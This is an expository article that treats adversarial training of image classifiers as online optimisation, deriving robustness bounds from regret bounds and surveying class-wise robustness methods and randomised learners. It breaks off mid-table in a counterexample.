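# Adversarial training as online optimisation, and the robustness bounds that follow

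## What is adversarial training, and in what sense is it online optimisation?

Adversarial training teaches machine-learning models to withstand inputs deliberately altered to cause errors. An attack searches for altered inputs on which the current model does badly, training adjusts the model to do better on those inputs, and the attack then starts afresh on the adjusted model. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes ample experimental evidence that this makes models harder to fool, but criticises the method as conservative and computationally demanding.

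Online optimisation is a branch of mathematics that studies decisions made in rounds. In each round, a learner commits to a choice, and an opponent then reveals the loss for each possible choice. Adversarial training has a similar structure, with the model as the learner and the attack as the opponent, so theorems about online learners can yield guarantees about adversarially trained models. The usefulness of those guarantees depends on how closely adversarial training matches the online setting, and in some places the match is fairly rough.

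### Adversarial examples and the robust loss

An adversarial example is an input made by slightly changing a real one so that it still looks natural but the model gives a wrong answer. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that imperceptible changes to a test image could alter a network's prediction arbitrarily. The best-known case is in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), where Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy shifted every pixel value in a photograph of a panda up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look the same to a human, but the classifier's answer changed from "panda" to "gibbon". Surveys such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprint the illustration.

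Goodfellow and colleagues argue that such a small change matters because an image has so many pixels. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every input by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction hurts the classifier, the total shifts by $\epsilon$ times the number of inputs times the average size of a weight. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values for each, has about 150,000 inputs, so steps of 0.007 shift the total by roughly a thousand times the average size of a weight. Under this kind of attack, with a larger $\epsilon$ of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the error rate of a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%.

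Reasoning about attacks in general requires a *perturbation set*, the collection of changes to an input that the attacker is allowed to make. For images, the usual set is the one in the panda example, which contains every change that moves no pixel value by more than $\epsilon$. This is a crude modelling choice. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees leaves it recognisable but falls well outside the set. And if $\epsilon$ exceeds half the full range of brightness, the attacker can turn every picture the same uniform grey, so no classifier can tell them apart.

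With the set fixed, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim of training as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for an input with correct label $y$, $L$ for the loss (a number that is large when the model answers badly), $S$ for the perturbation set and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the data. The *robust loss* $\rho(\theta)$ is the average loss when each input is replaced by the worst one in its perturbation set. The maximum is inside the average, so the attacker chooses a separate perturbation for each input, knowing the weights. A model whose robust loss is close to zero is safe against every permitted attack, whatever algorithm the attacker uses.

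For linear models, the inner maximum has an exact formula. With labels $y = \pm 1$, the ordinary logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x})$ becomes $\ln(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x+\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1})$, where $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Theorists still use this expression, for instance in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026), because it lets them study training without worrying about the quality of the attack. Neural networks have no such formula, so the attack has to be a search.

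### One step of adversarial training

The standard search is projected gradient descent, PGD for short. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input tells, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would raise the loss. PGD follows these directions in small steps and pulls the result back whenever it strays outside the perturbation set. One step of training in the manner of Mądry and colleagues then goes as follows:

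1. Draw a batch of labelled inputs from the training data.
2. Move each input $x$ to a random starting point $x^0$ within its perturbation set.
3. Repeat $x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y)\big)$ a fixed number of times, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ resets any pixel that has moved by more than $\epsilon$ to the nearest permitted value.
4. Hold the perturbed inputs fixed, compute the gradient of their loss with respect to the weights $\theta$, and move the weights a small step downhill.

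On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the limit $\epsilon$ was 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The attack took 7 steps of size 2, enough to move a pixel almost from one end of its permitted range to the other. The resulting network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step version of the attack. Ordinary training of the same wide network gave 95.2% on unaltered images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, adversarial training gave 98.8% without an attack and 89.3% under the strongest one tried.

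Step 4 treats the perturbation as a constant, although the attacker would respond to any change in the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and the perturbation is the worst one, because the gradient at that perturbation then gives a downhill direction for the robust loss. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that neither condition holds for their networks, and relied instead on observing that the loss on attacked inputs fell steadily during training.

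### Online optimisation and regret

*Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (Hazan, 2019) gives the example of a spam filter. Messages arrive one after another and senders adapt to the filter, so it makes little sense to assume that tomorrow's mail will resemble today's. In each round $t$, the learner commits to a choice $\theta_t$ from a permitted set. An opponent then reveals a loss function $f_t$, and the learner incurs the loss $f_t(\theta_t)$. The opponent may choose any $f_t$ within limits on the function's size and shape, and may base that choice on $\theta_t$.

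Against such an opponent no learner can promise a low total loss, because the opponent might make every choice expensive. The standard yardstick is therefore relative. *Regret* after $T$ rounds is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single choice in hindsight:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(\theta_t) - \min_{\theta} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(\theta).$$

A learner is *no-regret* if $R_T/T$ tends to zero against every permitted opponent. On average, it eventually does about as well as if it had known the best fixed choice from the start.

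The simplest no-regret learner is online gradient descent, which Zinkevich (2003), in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*, introduced. After each round it takes a step downhill on the loss function just revealed, $\theta_{t+1} = \Pi\big(\theta_t - \eta_t \nabla f_t(\theta_t)\big)$, where $\eta_t$ is the step size and $\Pi$ now returns the choice to the permitted set. It makes no attempt to predict the next loss function. Even so, if the permitted set has diameter $D$, the gradients have length at most $G$, and the losses are convex, Hazan shows that $R_T \le \tfrac{3}{2}GD\sqrt{T}$ with step sizes $\eta_t = D/(G\sqrt{t})$. (A function is convex if its value at a mixture of two points is never more than the same mixture of its values at those points.)

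The proof tracks the squared distance between $\theta_t$ and the best fixed choice $\theta^*$. If the learner's loss in a round exceeds that of $\theta^*$ by $r$, convexity ensures that a step of constant size $\eta$ reduces this squared distance by at least $2\eta r - \eta^2G^2$. The squared distance starts at no more than $D^2$ and cannot fall below zero, so the total excess loss is at most $\tfrac12(D^2/\eta + \eta G^2T)$. Choosing $\eta = D/(G\sqrt{T})$ makes this bound $GD\sqrt{T}$. The shrinking steps in Hazan's version increase the bound by a factor of 3/2 but remove the need to know $T$ in advance. With $G = D = 1$, Hazan's version bounds the average regret after 10,000 rounds by 0.015, and halving that bound takes four times as many rounds. No algorithm can improve on the order of $\sqrt{T}$ for convex losses in general, even if the losses are drawn at random from a fixed distribution.

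### Zero-sum games

If the opponent only wants to maximise the learner's loss, the two are playing a *zero-sum game*, in which whatever one side loses the other gains. A *best response* is the optimal choice against the opponent's current move. An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by deviating alone. In rock, paper, scissors, the best response to rock is paper. No pair of fixed moves is an equilibrium, but the players are in equilibrium if both choose among the three moves at random with equal probability.

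The robust loss lets the attacker move second, after seeing the model. Seeing the other player's choice can help the second player and never hurts. Von Neumann's minmax theorem shows that this advantage disappears in games with finitely many moves if both players can randomise and the second player sees only the first player's probabilities, not the move drawn.

### Matching the two

The correspondence between the two procedures is as follows.

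| Online optimisation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|
| The learner's choice $\theta_t$ | The model's weights at training step $t$ |
| The opponent's move | The perturbations that the attack finds for the batch |
| The loss function $f_t$ | The loss on the perturbed batch, as a function of the weights |
| A round | One attack followed by one update |
| The best single choice in hindsight | The one model that does best on all the perturbed batches of the whole run |

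Each weight update in adversarial training is a step of online gradient descent, usually without the projection. Once the attack has finished, the perturbed batch is fixed and defines a function $f_t$ of the weights. The gradient in step 4 of the training procedure is exactly $\nabla f_t(\theta_t)$. The attack depends on the current weights, but the online protocol allows this.

*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) idealises the same procedure differently, as alternating best responses. The attacker finds the worst perturbation for the current model, and the defender then switches to whichever model is optimal against that perturbation. Practice lies between the two idealisations. Several steps of PGD come reasonably close to the attacker's best response, but a single gradient step on the weights is far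 from the defender's. Because that step is small, the updated model still partly reflects earlier attacks, whereas a full best response would depend only on the latest one.

Regret also doesn't measure whether the best fixed model is any good. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks ended up giving the same answer to every input. Such a learner may have very little regret, because no network of its size would have done much better.

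### Where the match is loose

The first difficulty is that the attack is a heuristic. The robust loss is defined by the worst perturbation in the set, but training uses only the one that the attack finds. The loss under this attack, the *surrogate loss*, is at most the robust loss, and the difference between them is the *attack gap*. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues "was designed to be *fast*, rather than optimal". The CIFAR-10 network above scored 56.1% against that one-step attack, 50.0% against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20, so its accuracy against a perfect attack is at most 45.8%. In support of PGD, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conceded that this does not rule out isolated perturbations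 that are much worse.

The lack of convexity is a bigger problem for the theory. A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, and the proof of the regret bound for online gradient descent uses convexity in its first step. Hazan gives a simple example. Suppose the learner must pick one of two options in each round by a fixed rule, and the opponent always makes the picked option wrong and the other right. The learner is wrong in every round, while the better option is wrong in at most half of them, so regret grows in proportion to $T$ and average regret does not approach zero. In a convex problem, the learner could also choose a point between the two options, and its loss would be no higher than the corresponding weighted average of their losses. Neural networks don't have this guarantee, and averaging the weights of two good networks may produce a useless one.

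A regret bound also gives no guarantee by itself for the model people usually deploy, which is the *last iterate*, the final model from training. Regret adds up the losses of all the models produced during the run, so it can be low even if the last model's loss is high. For convex losses, the bound does carry over to the *average iterate*, the model whose weights are the average of all those produced in training.

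### Where the idea came from

Researchers used no-regret learners to solve games before adversarial examples were discovered. In *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, Freund and Schapire (1996) studied a learner that keeps a weight on each of its $n$ possible moves, lowers the weights of moves that did badly, and picks each move with probability proportional to its weight. Over $T$ rounds, its average loss exceeds that of the best fixed strategy by at most $\sqrt{2\ln n/T} + (\ln n)/T$. They then showed that if the opponent plays a best response in every round, the average of the learner's strategies comes close to optimal for the game, which also gave them a short new proof of the minmax theorem. *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999) is the journal version of this work. Adversarial training aims at the same arrangement, in which a learner adjusts gradually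 against an opponent that responds optimally.

In *Oracle-Based Robust Optimization via Online Learning* (2014, published 2015), Ben-Tal, Koren and colleagues applied the method to robust optimisation, the older field of finding decisions that work for every plausible value of some uncertain data. Their scheme needs only an existing solver for the ordinary problem. Online gradient descent updates the uncertain data, and the solver finds a decision for each new version. The average of these decisions is approximately robust after a number of solver calls proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is now the tolerated error. Adversarial training reverses these roles, since the decision (the model) changes gradually and the data are fully optimised against each version of it.

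Adversarial training began in more practical work. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of clean and freshly attacked digits, which cut the error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. They noted that this could be seen as learning to play a game against an adversary. In *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited* (2017, revised 2021), Pokutta and Xu treated adversarial training as a robust optimisation problem that is often non-convex and too hard to solve exactly. They placed the methods of Ben-Tal and colleagues and of Mądry and colleagues under a single online-learning scheme. They also found that one of Ben-Tal and colleagues' two algorithms can fail, because its learner randomises and its opponent sees the result before moving.

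## How does a regret bound become a robustness bound?

A few lines of algebra turn a regret bound into an upper bound on the robust loss of adversarially trained models. This upper bound is the sum of the best robust loss that any permitted model achieves, the regret divided by the number of rounds, and the average attack gap.

### The derivation

Let $u$ be a complete attack, with one permitted perturbation for every training example, and let $f(\theta,u)$ be the average loss of the model $\theta$ under that attack. The robust loss on the training data is $\rho(\theta)=\max_u f(\theta,u)$. In round $t$ the current model is $\theta_t$, the attack algorithm returns $u_t$, and the learner's loss function is $f_t(\theta)=f(\theta,u_t)$. The attack gap in that round is $g_t=\rho(\theta_t)-f_t(\theta_t)$. Let $\theta_{\text{rob}}$ be the permitted model with the smallest robust loss.

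The first line splits the average robust loss of the models into the loss seen in training and the part that the attack missed:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\rho(\theta_t)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T f_t(\theta_t)+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T g_t.$$

This only restates the definition of the attack gap, so it assumes nothing. The second line restates the definition of regret:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T f_t(\theta_t)=\min_\theta\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T f_t(\theta)+\frac{R_T}{T}.$$

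The third line brings in robustness:

$$\min_\theta\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T f_t(\theta)\;\le\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T f_t(\theta_{\text{rob}})\;\le\;\rho(\theta_{\text{rob}}).$$

The first inequality holds because a minimum is no larger than the value at any candidate. The second holds because each $u_t$ is a permitted attack, and no permitted attack can push the loss of $\theta_{\text{rob}}$ above its robust loss. This assumes that the training attack stays inside the perturbation set that defines $\rho$. If training used larger perturbations, the second inequality would no longer follow.

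Putting the three together gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\rho(\theta_t)\;\le\;\min_\theta\rho(\theta)+\frac{R_T}{T}+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T g_t.$$

The argument so far has not assumed convexity. The inequality holds for any learner and any permitted attack, though a bad learner makes the regret term large and a bad attack makes the gap term large. In practice, training attacks a random batch in each round instead of the whole training set, so the inequality holds on average over the draw of the batches, but not necessarily in every run.

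The first line is useful by itself. After a run, we know the average loss on the attacked batches, and it differs from the models' average robust loss only by the attack gap. The regret bound also lets us predict, before training starts, that the attacked loss will end up close to the best achievable.

### A worked example

Suppose the loss is convex in the weights, any two permitted settings of the weights are at most $D=10$ apart, and gradients have length at most $G=1$. Over $T=10{,}000$ rounds of online gradient descent with a fixed step size of 0.1, regret is at most $GD\sqrt T=1\times10\times100=1{,}000$, or 0.1 per round. If the best robust loss is 0.2 and the average attack gap is 0.05, the models' average robust loss is at most $0.2+0.1+0.05=0.35$.

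Halving the regret term takes four times as many rounds:

| Rounds | Regret term | Bound on average robust loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| 40,000 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 160,000 | 0.025 | 0.275 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

More training rounds can't bring the bound below 0.25, because they don't reduce the other two terms. After the first few rows of the table, a better attack or a richer class of models lowers the bound more than a longer run does.

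Hazan shows that no algorithm can avoid this fourfold increase in general by considering a learner that must pick a point in an $n$-dimensional cube whose coordinates run from −1 to 1. In each round, the loss is the sum of the coordinates, each multiplied by a fresh random sign. The learner can't predict the signs, so its expected loss is zero whatever it does. But over $T$ rounds, the signs for each coordinate typically add up to about $\sqrt T$ or $-\sqrt T$. A fixed corner whose coordinates have the opposite signs to these sums would have a total loss of about $-n\sqrt T$, so the learner's expected regret is about $n\sqrt T$. This matches $GD\sqrt T$ up to a constant, because the cube has diameter $2\sqrt n$ and the gradients have length $\sqrt n$.

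This limit does not apply to losses with more curvature. A loss is $\alpha$-strongly convex if it curves upwards by at least $\alpha$ in every direction. *Logarithmic Regret for Online Gradient Descent Beyond Strong Convexity* (2018) restates the result that, for such losses, online gradient descent with different step sizes has regret of order $(G^2/\alpha)\log T$. Going from 10,000 to 40,000 rounds would then cut the average regret by a factor of about 3.5 instead of 2. Adding a penalty on the squared size of the weights gives any convex loss this curvature, but the bound then applies to the penalised loss, which is not quite the quantity of interest.

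### From a run of models to a single model

The inequality concerns the average robust loss of all the models in the run, but people usually want one model. If the loss is convex in the weights, they can take the average iterate $\bar\theta$. The robust loss is then convex too. At a mixture of two models, the worst attack costs at most the same mixture of what it costs on each model separately, and neither of those costs exceeds the robust loss of that model. It follows that

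$$\rho(\bar\theta)\le\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\rho(\theta_t).$$

In the example, the average iterate therefore has a robust loss of at most 0.35. The set of permitted weights must also be convex, since otherwise the average might fall outside it.

Without convexity, the simplest option is to pick one of the $T$ models at random. Its expected robust loss is the average on the left of the main inequality, so the same bound applies. The guarantee is weaker because the chosen model can be much worse than the average. If the loss is non-negative and the average is 0.35, fewer than half of the models can have a robust loss above 0.7, but a few could still have a very high loss, possibly including the final model of the run.

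A third option is to keep all the models and average their predictions. Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, point out that the usual loss functions, such as cross-entropy for classifiers, are convex in the prediction even when they are far from convex in the weights. Because of this convexity, the combined classifier's loss on any perturbed input is at most the average of the individual losses on that input, so its robust loss is at most the average robust loss. But every prediction requires running all $T$ networks.

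These options make the step from many models to one valid, but they don't make the regret small. In the earlier example, where a learner must pick one of two options, the average regret stays at one half or more no matter how long the run is, so the inequality is true but gives no useful bound.

### Attackers that learn

Pokutta and Xu prove two versions of the bound, which differ in how the two players move. In their Theorem 4.4, both are online learners. One chooses models, the other chooses attacks, and in each round both commit using only what happened in earlier rounds. If the learners' regrets over $T$ rounds are at most $R_\theta$ and $R_u$, each with probability at least $1-\delta$, then with probability at least $1-2\delta$

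$$\rho(\bar\theta)-\min_\theta\rho(\theta)\le\frac{R_\theta+R_u}{T}.$$

The proof adds the two regret inequalities. The total incurred loss appears in both with opposite signs, so it cancels. Because the loss is convex in the weights, the result then extends to the average iterate.

The attacker's regret has replaced the attack gap, and keeping it small is a weaker requirement. A small attack gap requires a nearly optimal attack on each model in turn, whereas small regret only requires the attacker to do about as well as the best single attack used throughout. Suppose the model is a number between −1 and 1, the attack is either −1 or 1, and the loss is their product. The model cycles through 1, 1, −1, −1 while the attack cycles through 1, −1, −1, 1. The losses sum to zero over each cycle, and neither player could have done better with a fixed choice, so both regrets are zero. Yet every model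 in the run has a robust loss of 1, the worst possible. Only the average model, which is 0, is robust. So Theorem 4.4 depends on averaging in a way that the main inequality does not, and a model drawn at random from such a run is safe only against an attacker who doesn't see which one was drawn.

In Theorem 4.6 only the attacker is an online learner. The model player has an optimisation oracle, a subroutine that returns the best model for any given attack, and responds to each attack as it comes. A player who always responds perfectly adds no regret of its own, so with probability at least $1-\delta$

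$$\rho(\bar\theta)-\min_\theta\rho(\theta)\le\frac{R_u}{T}.$$

Adversarial training reverses these roles. Pokutta and Xu cover this case in their appendix, where the bound becomes $R_\theta/T$, the main inequality with an attack gap of zero. Whichever player faces the oracle must keep its regret low even though the opponent moves after seeing its choice. Online gradient descent does this because it is deterministic, but some randomised learners fail.

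The gradient method of Ben-Tal and colleagues is an instance of Theorem 4.6. With a solver accurate to within $\epsilon$, it calls the solver at most about $G^2D^2/\epsilon^2$ times. The average decision then violates each constraint by at most $2\epsilon$, where one $\epsilon$ comes from the solver and the other from the attacker's regret. If the solver finds that some version of the data has no solution, the robust problem has none either, and the method stops. For linear programs whose noise has total magnitude 1, with an $\epsilon$ of 0.01, the bound is 40,000 calls regardless of the number of variables, and each call solves a linear program no harder than the original.

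Ben-Tal and colleagues' second method handles cases that the gradient method cannot, such as quadratic programs with uncertain coefficients. The usual approach converts these to semidefinite programs, but semidefinite solvers can only handle problems a hundred to a thousand times smaller than quadratic solvers can. The second method keeps the quadratic solver and adds a subroutine that finds the worst noise, but Pokutta and Xu found that it can fail. Both methods test whether a decision meets a set of constraints, so minimising a cost requires a binary search over its possible values. *Online First-Order Framework for Robust Convex Optimization* (2016) shows that a small change to the solver's task removes the need for this search.

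### Why the attack need not be concave

Textbook results on games with continuous choices usually assume that the loss is convex in one player's choice and concave in the other's (a function is concave if its negative is convex). The bounds above need convexity in the model but not concavity in the attack, because the proofs average models but never attacks. Averaging could easily make attacks ineffective. If one perturbation brightens a pixel and another darkens it by the same amount, both may fool the classifier while their average leaves the image unchanged.

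Without concavity, an equilibrium between a single model and a single attack is not guaranteed. Pokutta and Xu note that the run yields a nearly optimal choice only for the model player. That is enough for adversarial training, since nobody plans to deploy the attack.

Concavity can still matter indirectly, by affecting how well the attacker finds the worst perturbation. Ben-Tal and colleagues' gradient method assumes concavity because its attacker uses gradient ascent, whose regret bound requires it. An attacker that finds the worst case another way doesn't need concavity. For example, the logistic loss of a linear classifier is convex in the perturbation, not concave, but the worst perturbation has an exact formula. Adversarial training of such a classifier, with bounded weights and inputs, therefore meets every assumption of the derivation and has an attack gap of zero.

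### When the model player is only approximately optimal

An exact oracle for the model player is unrealistic if the model is a neural network. Chen and colleagues ask what happens if the oracle is merely decent. They consider $m$ loss functions with values between 0 and 1, for instance the losses of a classifier under $m$ kinds of image corruption, and want a low loss on the worst of them. The attacker keeps a weight on each loss function and raises it exponentially with the losses so far. The model player trains on the weighted mixture, and its loss there is at most $\alpha$ times the smallest possible, for some $\alpha\ge1$. If $\tau$ is the best worst-case loss of any single model, a model drawn at random from the run satisfies

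$$\max_i\ \mathbb{E}\big[L_i(\theta)\big]\le\alpha\tau+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{T}}.$$

With four corruptions and 50 rounds, the last term is about 0.24. If $\tau=0.2$, the bound is 0.44 with exact training and 0.54 with $\alpha=1.5$. More rounds shrink the 0.24 towards zero but leave the extra 0.1, so mediocre training permanently weakens the guarantee, much as a mediocre attack does in the main inequality. This extra amount is proportional to $\tau$, so a multiplicative error is fairly harmless when a nearly perfect robust model exists. An additive error, where training always lands within some fixed amount of the optimum, adds that amount to the bound.

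Chen and colleagues also prove that finding a single solution that does nearly as well as the random draw is NP-hard in general, even if the oracle is exact and there are few loss functions.

Their experiment on handwritten digits supports averaging the predictions. They trained networks with one hidden layer for 50 rounds against each of four sets of four corruptions, then compared the random draw with the combined classifier. Under the worst corruption, the random draw's average cross-entropy loss was between 1.25 and 1.31, depending on the set. The combined classifier's loss was between 0.19 and 0.34, roughly four to seven times lower. The theory guarantees only that combining does not increase the loss, so it does not explain most of this gain. The random draw's losses also exceed the upper limit of 1 that the theorem assumes. Choosing among four fixed corruptions is also a far smaller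 problem than choosing a separate perturbation for every pixel.

### The bound is relative to the best model

Every version of the bound contains $\min_\theta\rho(\theta)$, the robust loss of the best model in the class, so the bound gives no useful guarantee if no model in the class is robust. For example, if there are ten equally common classes and the attacker can turn every picture the same grey, every classifier is wrong on at least 90% of attacked inputs. Even with zero regret and a perfect attack, the bound then cannot guarantee an error rate below 90%.

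Enlarging the class can lower the first term, but it often raises the second. In the worked example, doubling the permitted distance between weights from 10 to 20 doubles the regret term from 0.1 to 0.2, so the larger class improves the bound only if it contains a model whose robust loss is below 0.1. We cannot tell from the bound whether such a model exists, and for neural networks $\min_\theta\rho(\theta)$ is generally unknown. A low attacked loss in training is evidence that this minimum is small, provided that the attack gap is also small.

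### Letting an online learner choose the class

The same theory can be used to correct a weakness of ordinary adversarial training, which minimises an average and can therefore neglect whole classes of input. *GF-Score* (2026) credits Benz and colleagues (2021) with first reporting the problem; they found that robust accuracy can vary by more than 30 percentage points between classes. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (Zhi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined a robust CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy under attack was 71.9% for ships and 21.2% for cats, so an attacker who can choose which class to attack will target cats.

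Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher (2023), in *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*, replace the average over classes by a maximum. Their method, class-focused online learning, adds a second attacker that decides which class to stress. It is an online learner that keeps a weight for each of the $k$ classes, and each step goes as follows:

1. Draw a class. Half the time the draw is uniform, and half the time it follows the learned weights.
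2. Draw a training example from that class and perturb it with PGD.
3. Update the network on the perturbed example in the usual way.
4. Divide the loss by the probability of drawing that class, and raise the weight of the class exponentially with the result.

The division in step 4 corrects for the learner seeing the loss of only one class at a time. When a rarely drawn class does come up, its loss is scaled up proportionally, so the estimates are right on average. The uniform half of the draws keeps every probability above $1/(2k)$, which stops the division from producing enormous values. The extra computation is negligible compared with training the network.

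Pethick and colleagues bound the worst class's loss on the training data. They assume that the network makes at most $C$ errors in total on any sequence of attacked examples, which is a form of mistake bound. For an ensemble of $n$ models drawn at random from the run, the average loss on the worst class is then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

$$\frac{6C}{T}+\sqrt{\frac{4k\ln(2k/\delta)}{T}}+\frac{(1+2k)\ln(2k/\delta)}{3T}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2k/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{2\ln(2k/\delta)}{3n}.$$

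Ordinary training uses only one step in $k$ on a hard class and spends the rest on classes that may need no more work. Under this bound, the number of steps needed with the class chooser grows roughly with $C+k$, so finding the hard class adds to the number of steps needed to learn it but doesn't multiply it.

For CIFAR-10, however, the bound is numerically vacuous. With ten classes, $\delta=0.05$ and ten million training examples, the second and third terms total only about 0.005. But the first term reaches 1 once the network misclassifies one in six of its attacked training examples, and Pethick and colleagues put the average error at almost one half. The last two terms total 0.39 for an ensemble of 100 models and more than 7 for a single model, as used in the experiments.

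The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the worst class under a 20-step attack rose from 23.5% to 32.0%, while average accuracy fell by about one point. Against AutoAttack, a standard set of stronger attacks, worst-class accuracy rose from 12.6% to 20.7%, so the gain is not limited to the attack used in training. Choosing individual hard examples instead of hard classes raised worst-class accuracy only to 23.7%. The results vary a good deal between runs, though. In a separate comparison over three runs, the same setting averaged 30.8% with a standard deviation of about 5 points. Drawing classes uniformly 90% of the time instead of half the time gave 27.2% on the worst class, with almost no loss of average accuracy.

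Li and Liu (2023) developed a closely related method called worst-class adversarial training (*WAT*). They first tried setting the weights by hand. Raising the weight of the weakest CIFAR-10 class from 0.05 to 0.15 improved worst-class accuracy a lot and barely lowered the average, but raising it further to 0.25 lowered both. Their method sets the weights automatically with Hedge, the multiplicative-weights algorithm of Freund and Schapire. It updates them once per pass through the data, using the losses of all classes on a separate validation set, so it needs no estimates for unseen classes. The learner can also put weight on the overall average, as if it were another class.

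| Method and data | Attack in testing | Worst class, before and after | Average, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-focused learning, CIFAR-10 | 20-step PGD | 23.5% → 32.0% | 51.4% → 50.1% |
| Class-focused learning, CIFAR-100 | 20-step PGD | 0% → 4% | 28.2% → 25.2% |
| Class-focused learning, STL10 | 20-step PGD | 5.9% → 12.3% | 36.9% → 37.6% |
| WAT, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 21.7% → 30.1% | 48.6% → 46.0% |

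The rows for the two methods are not directly comparable, because WAT starts from TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that also penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and perturbed inputs. Li and Liu also tested an older remedy that gives more weight to more serious errors. It reached 29.2% on the worst class, nearly as good as WAT, but lowered the average to 40.3%. The online learner's main benefit here seems to be that it loses less accuracy on the other classes.

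WAT's theorem bounds $\max_k\min_t L_k(\theta_t)$, the loss on the worst class when each class is evaluated on the model from the run that has the lowest loss on it. This is weaker than a bound on the worst-class loss of a single model. One model could be good on cats and another on deer, and the bound would hold even if no model were good on both. The theorem also assumes that each class's average loss over the run exceeds its lowest loss by a certain factor, which is plausible if training makes steady progress, but the algorithm does not enforce it.

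Later work has moved away from online learners for this purpose. Zhi and colleagues object that Hedge updates the class weights separately from the network, so the two updates may work against each other. They instead derive a formula for the worst weights within a limited distance of equal weighting and build it into the training loss, and they report better results than earlier methods on several datasets. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, raise the more basic problem that the worst class in the training data may not be the worst in the test data. In their experiments, two methods that reweight classes by training performance made this mismatch worse. Instead of reweighting classes, they propose penalising the overall size of the confusion matrix, the table of how often the network mistakes each class for each of the others.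 WAT is partly protected from the mismatch because it sets its weights on validation data, but class-focused online learning takes its losses from the training examples.

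## Does the bound survive an attacker who sees the learner's random choices?

Online gradient descent makes no random choices for the attacker to see, but many other online learners rely on randomness to achieve low regret. Their bounds can fail completely if the attacker sees the current random choice before moving.

### What the opponent may know

In Hazan's example, a learner that picks one of two options by a fixed rule is wrong in every round. Freund and Schapire's learner avoids this by choosing at random. Over 10,000 rounds it makes, on average, at most about 118 more errors than the better option. This bound assumes that the opponent sets the losses before the random draw. An opponent who sees the draw first can again make every pick wrong, and the learner then makes at least 5,000 more errors than the better option.

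Pokutta and Xu call an adversary *anticipatory* if its move in a round may depend on the learner's random choices in that same round. A non-anticipatory adversary can react to everything the learner has done so far, but it can use only the randomness of earlier rounds. Researchers usually call the second kind "adaptive", as in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), so a theorem about adaptive adversaries does not cover anticipatory ones.

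A *strong learner* has low regret even against anticipatory adversaries, while a *weak learner* has low regret only against non-anticipatory ones. Deterministic learners that work against adversaries are usually strong, and learners that need randomness are usually weak. Multiplicative weights is strong if it plays the weighted average of its options, which is deterministic, and weak if it draws one option at random according to the weights.

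An attack such as PGD uses the current weights, so it is anticipatory if the defender has just drawn those weights at random, for instance by adding noise to them or picking one network from a pool. Ordinary adversarial training also involves chance, but this does not invalidate the bound for online gradient descent, because the bound holds for any initial weights and the random batch is part of the opponent's move. The class-focused method of Pethick and colleagues is also safe, because the network's weights are already fixed when it draws a class at random.

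### A published method that fails

Pokutta and Xu's counterexample concerns the second method of Ben-Tal and colleagues, in which the attacker is the online learner and a solver responds to each attack. The attacker uses *follow the perturbed leader*, which adds random noise to the running total of past rounds and picks whatever would have done best on the noisy total. The solver then finds the best decision against the attack just drawn, so it is an anticipatory adversary of the attacker.

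In the example, an attack $u$ is any point of the triangle with corners (1,1), (−1,−1) and (2,1), and a decision $x$ is any point of the triangle with corners (0,1), (−2,−1) and (0,0). The solver tries to maximise the score $u\cdot x$, and the attacker tries to minimise it. No decision scores at least 1 against every attack, because any decision's scores against (1,1) and (−1,−1) are negatives of each other, so one of them is at most 0. The best decision is (0,0), which scores 0 against every attack.

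Because the score is linear, the attacker always draws a corner of its triangle, and the solver answers with a corner of its own:

| Attack drawn | Score of (0,1) | Score of (−2,−1) | Score of (0,0) | Solver's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
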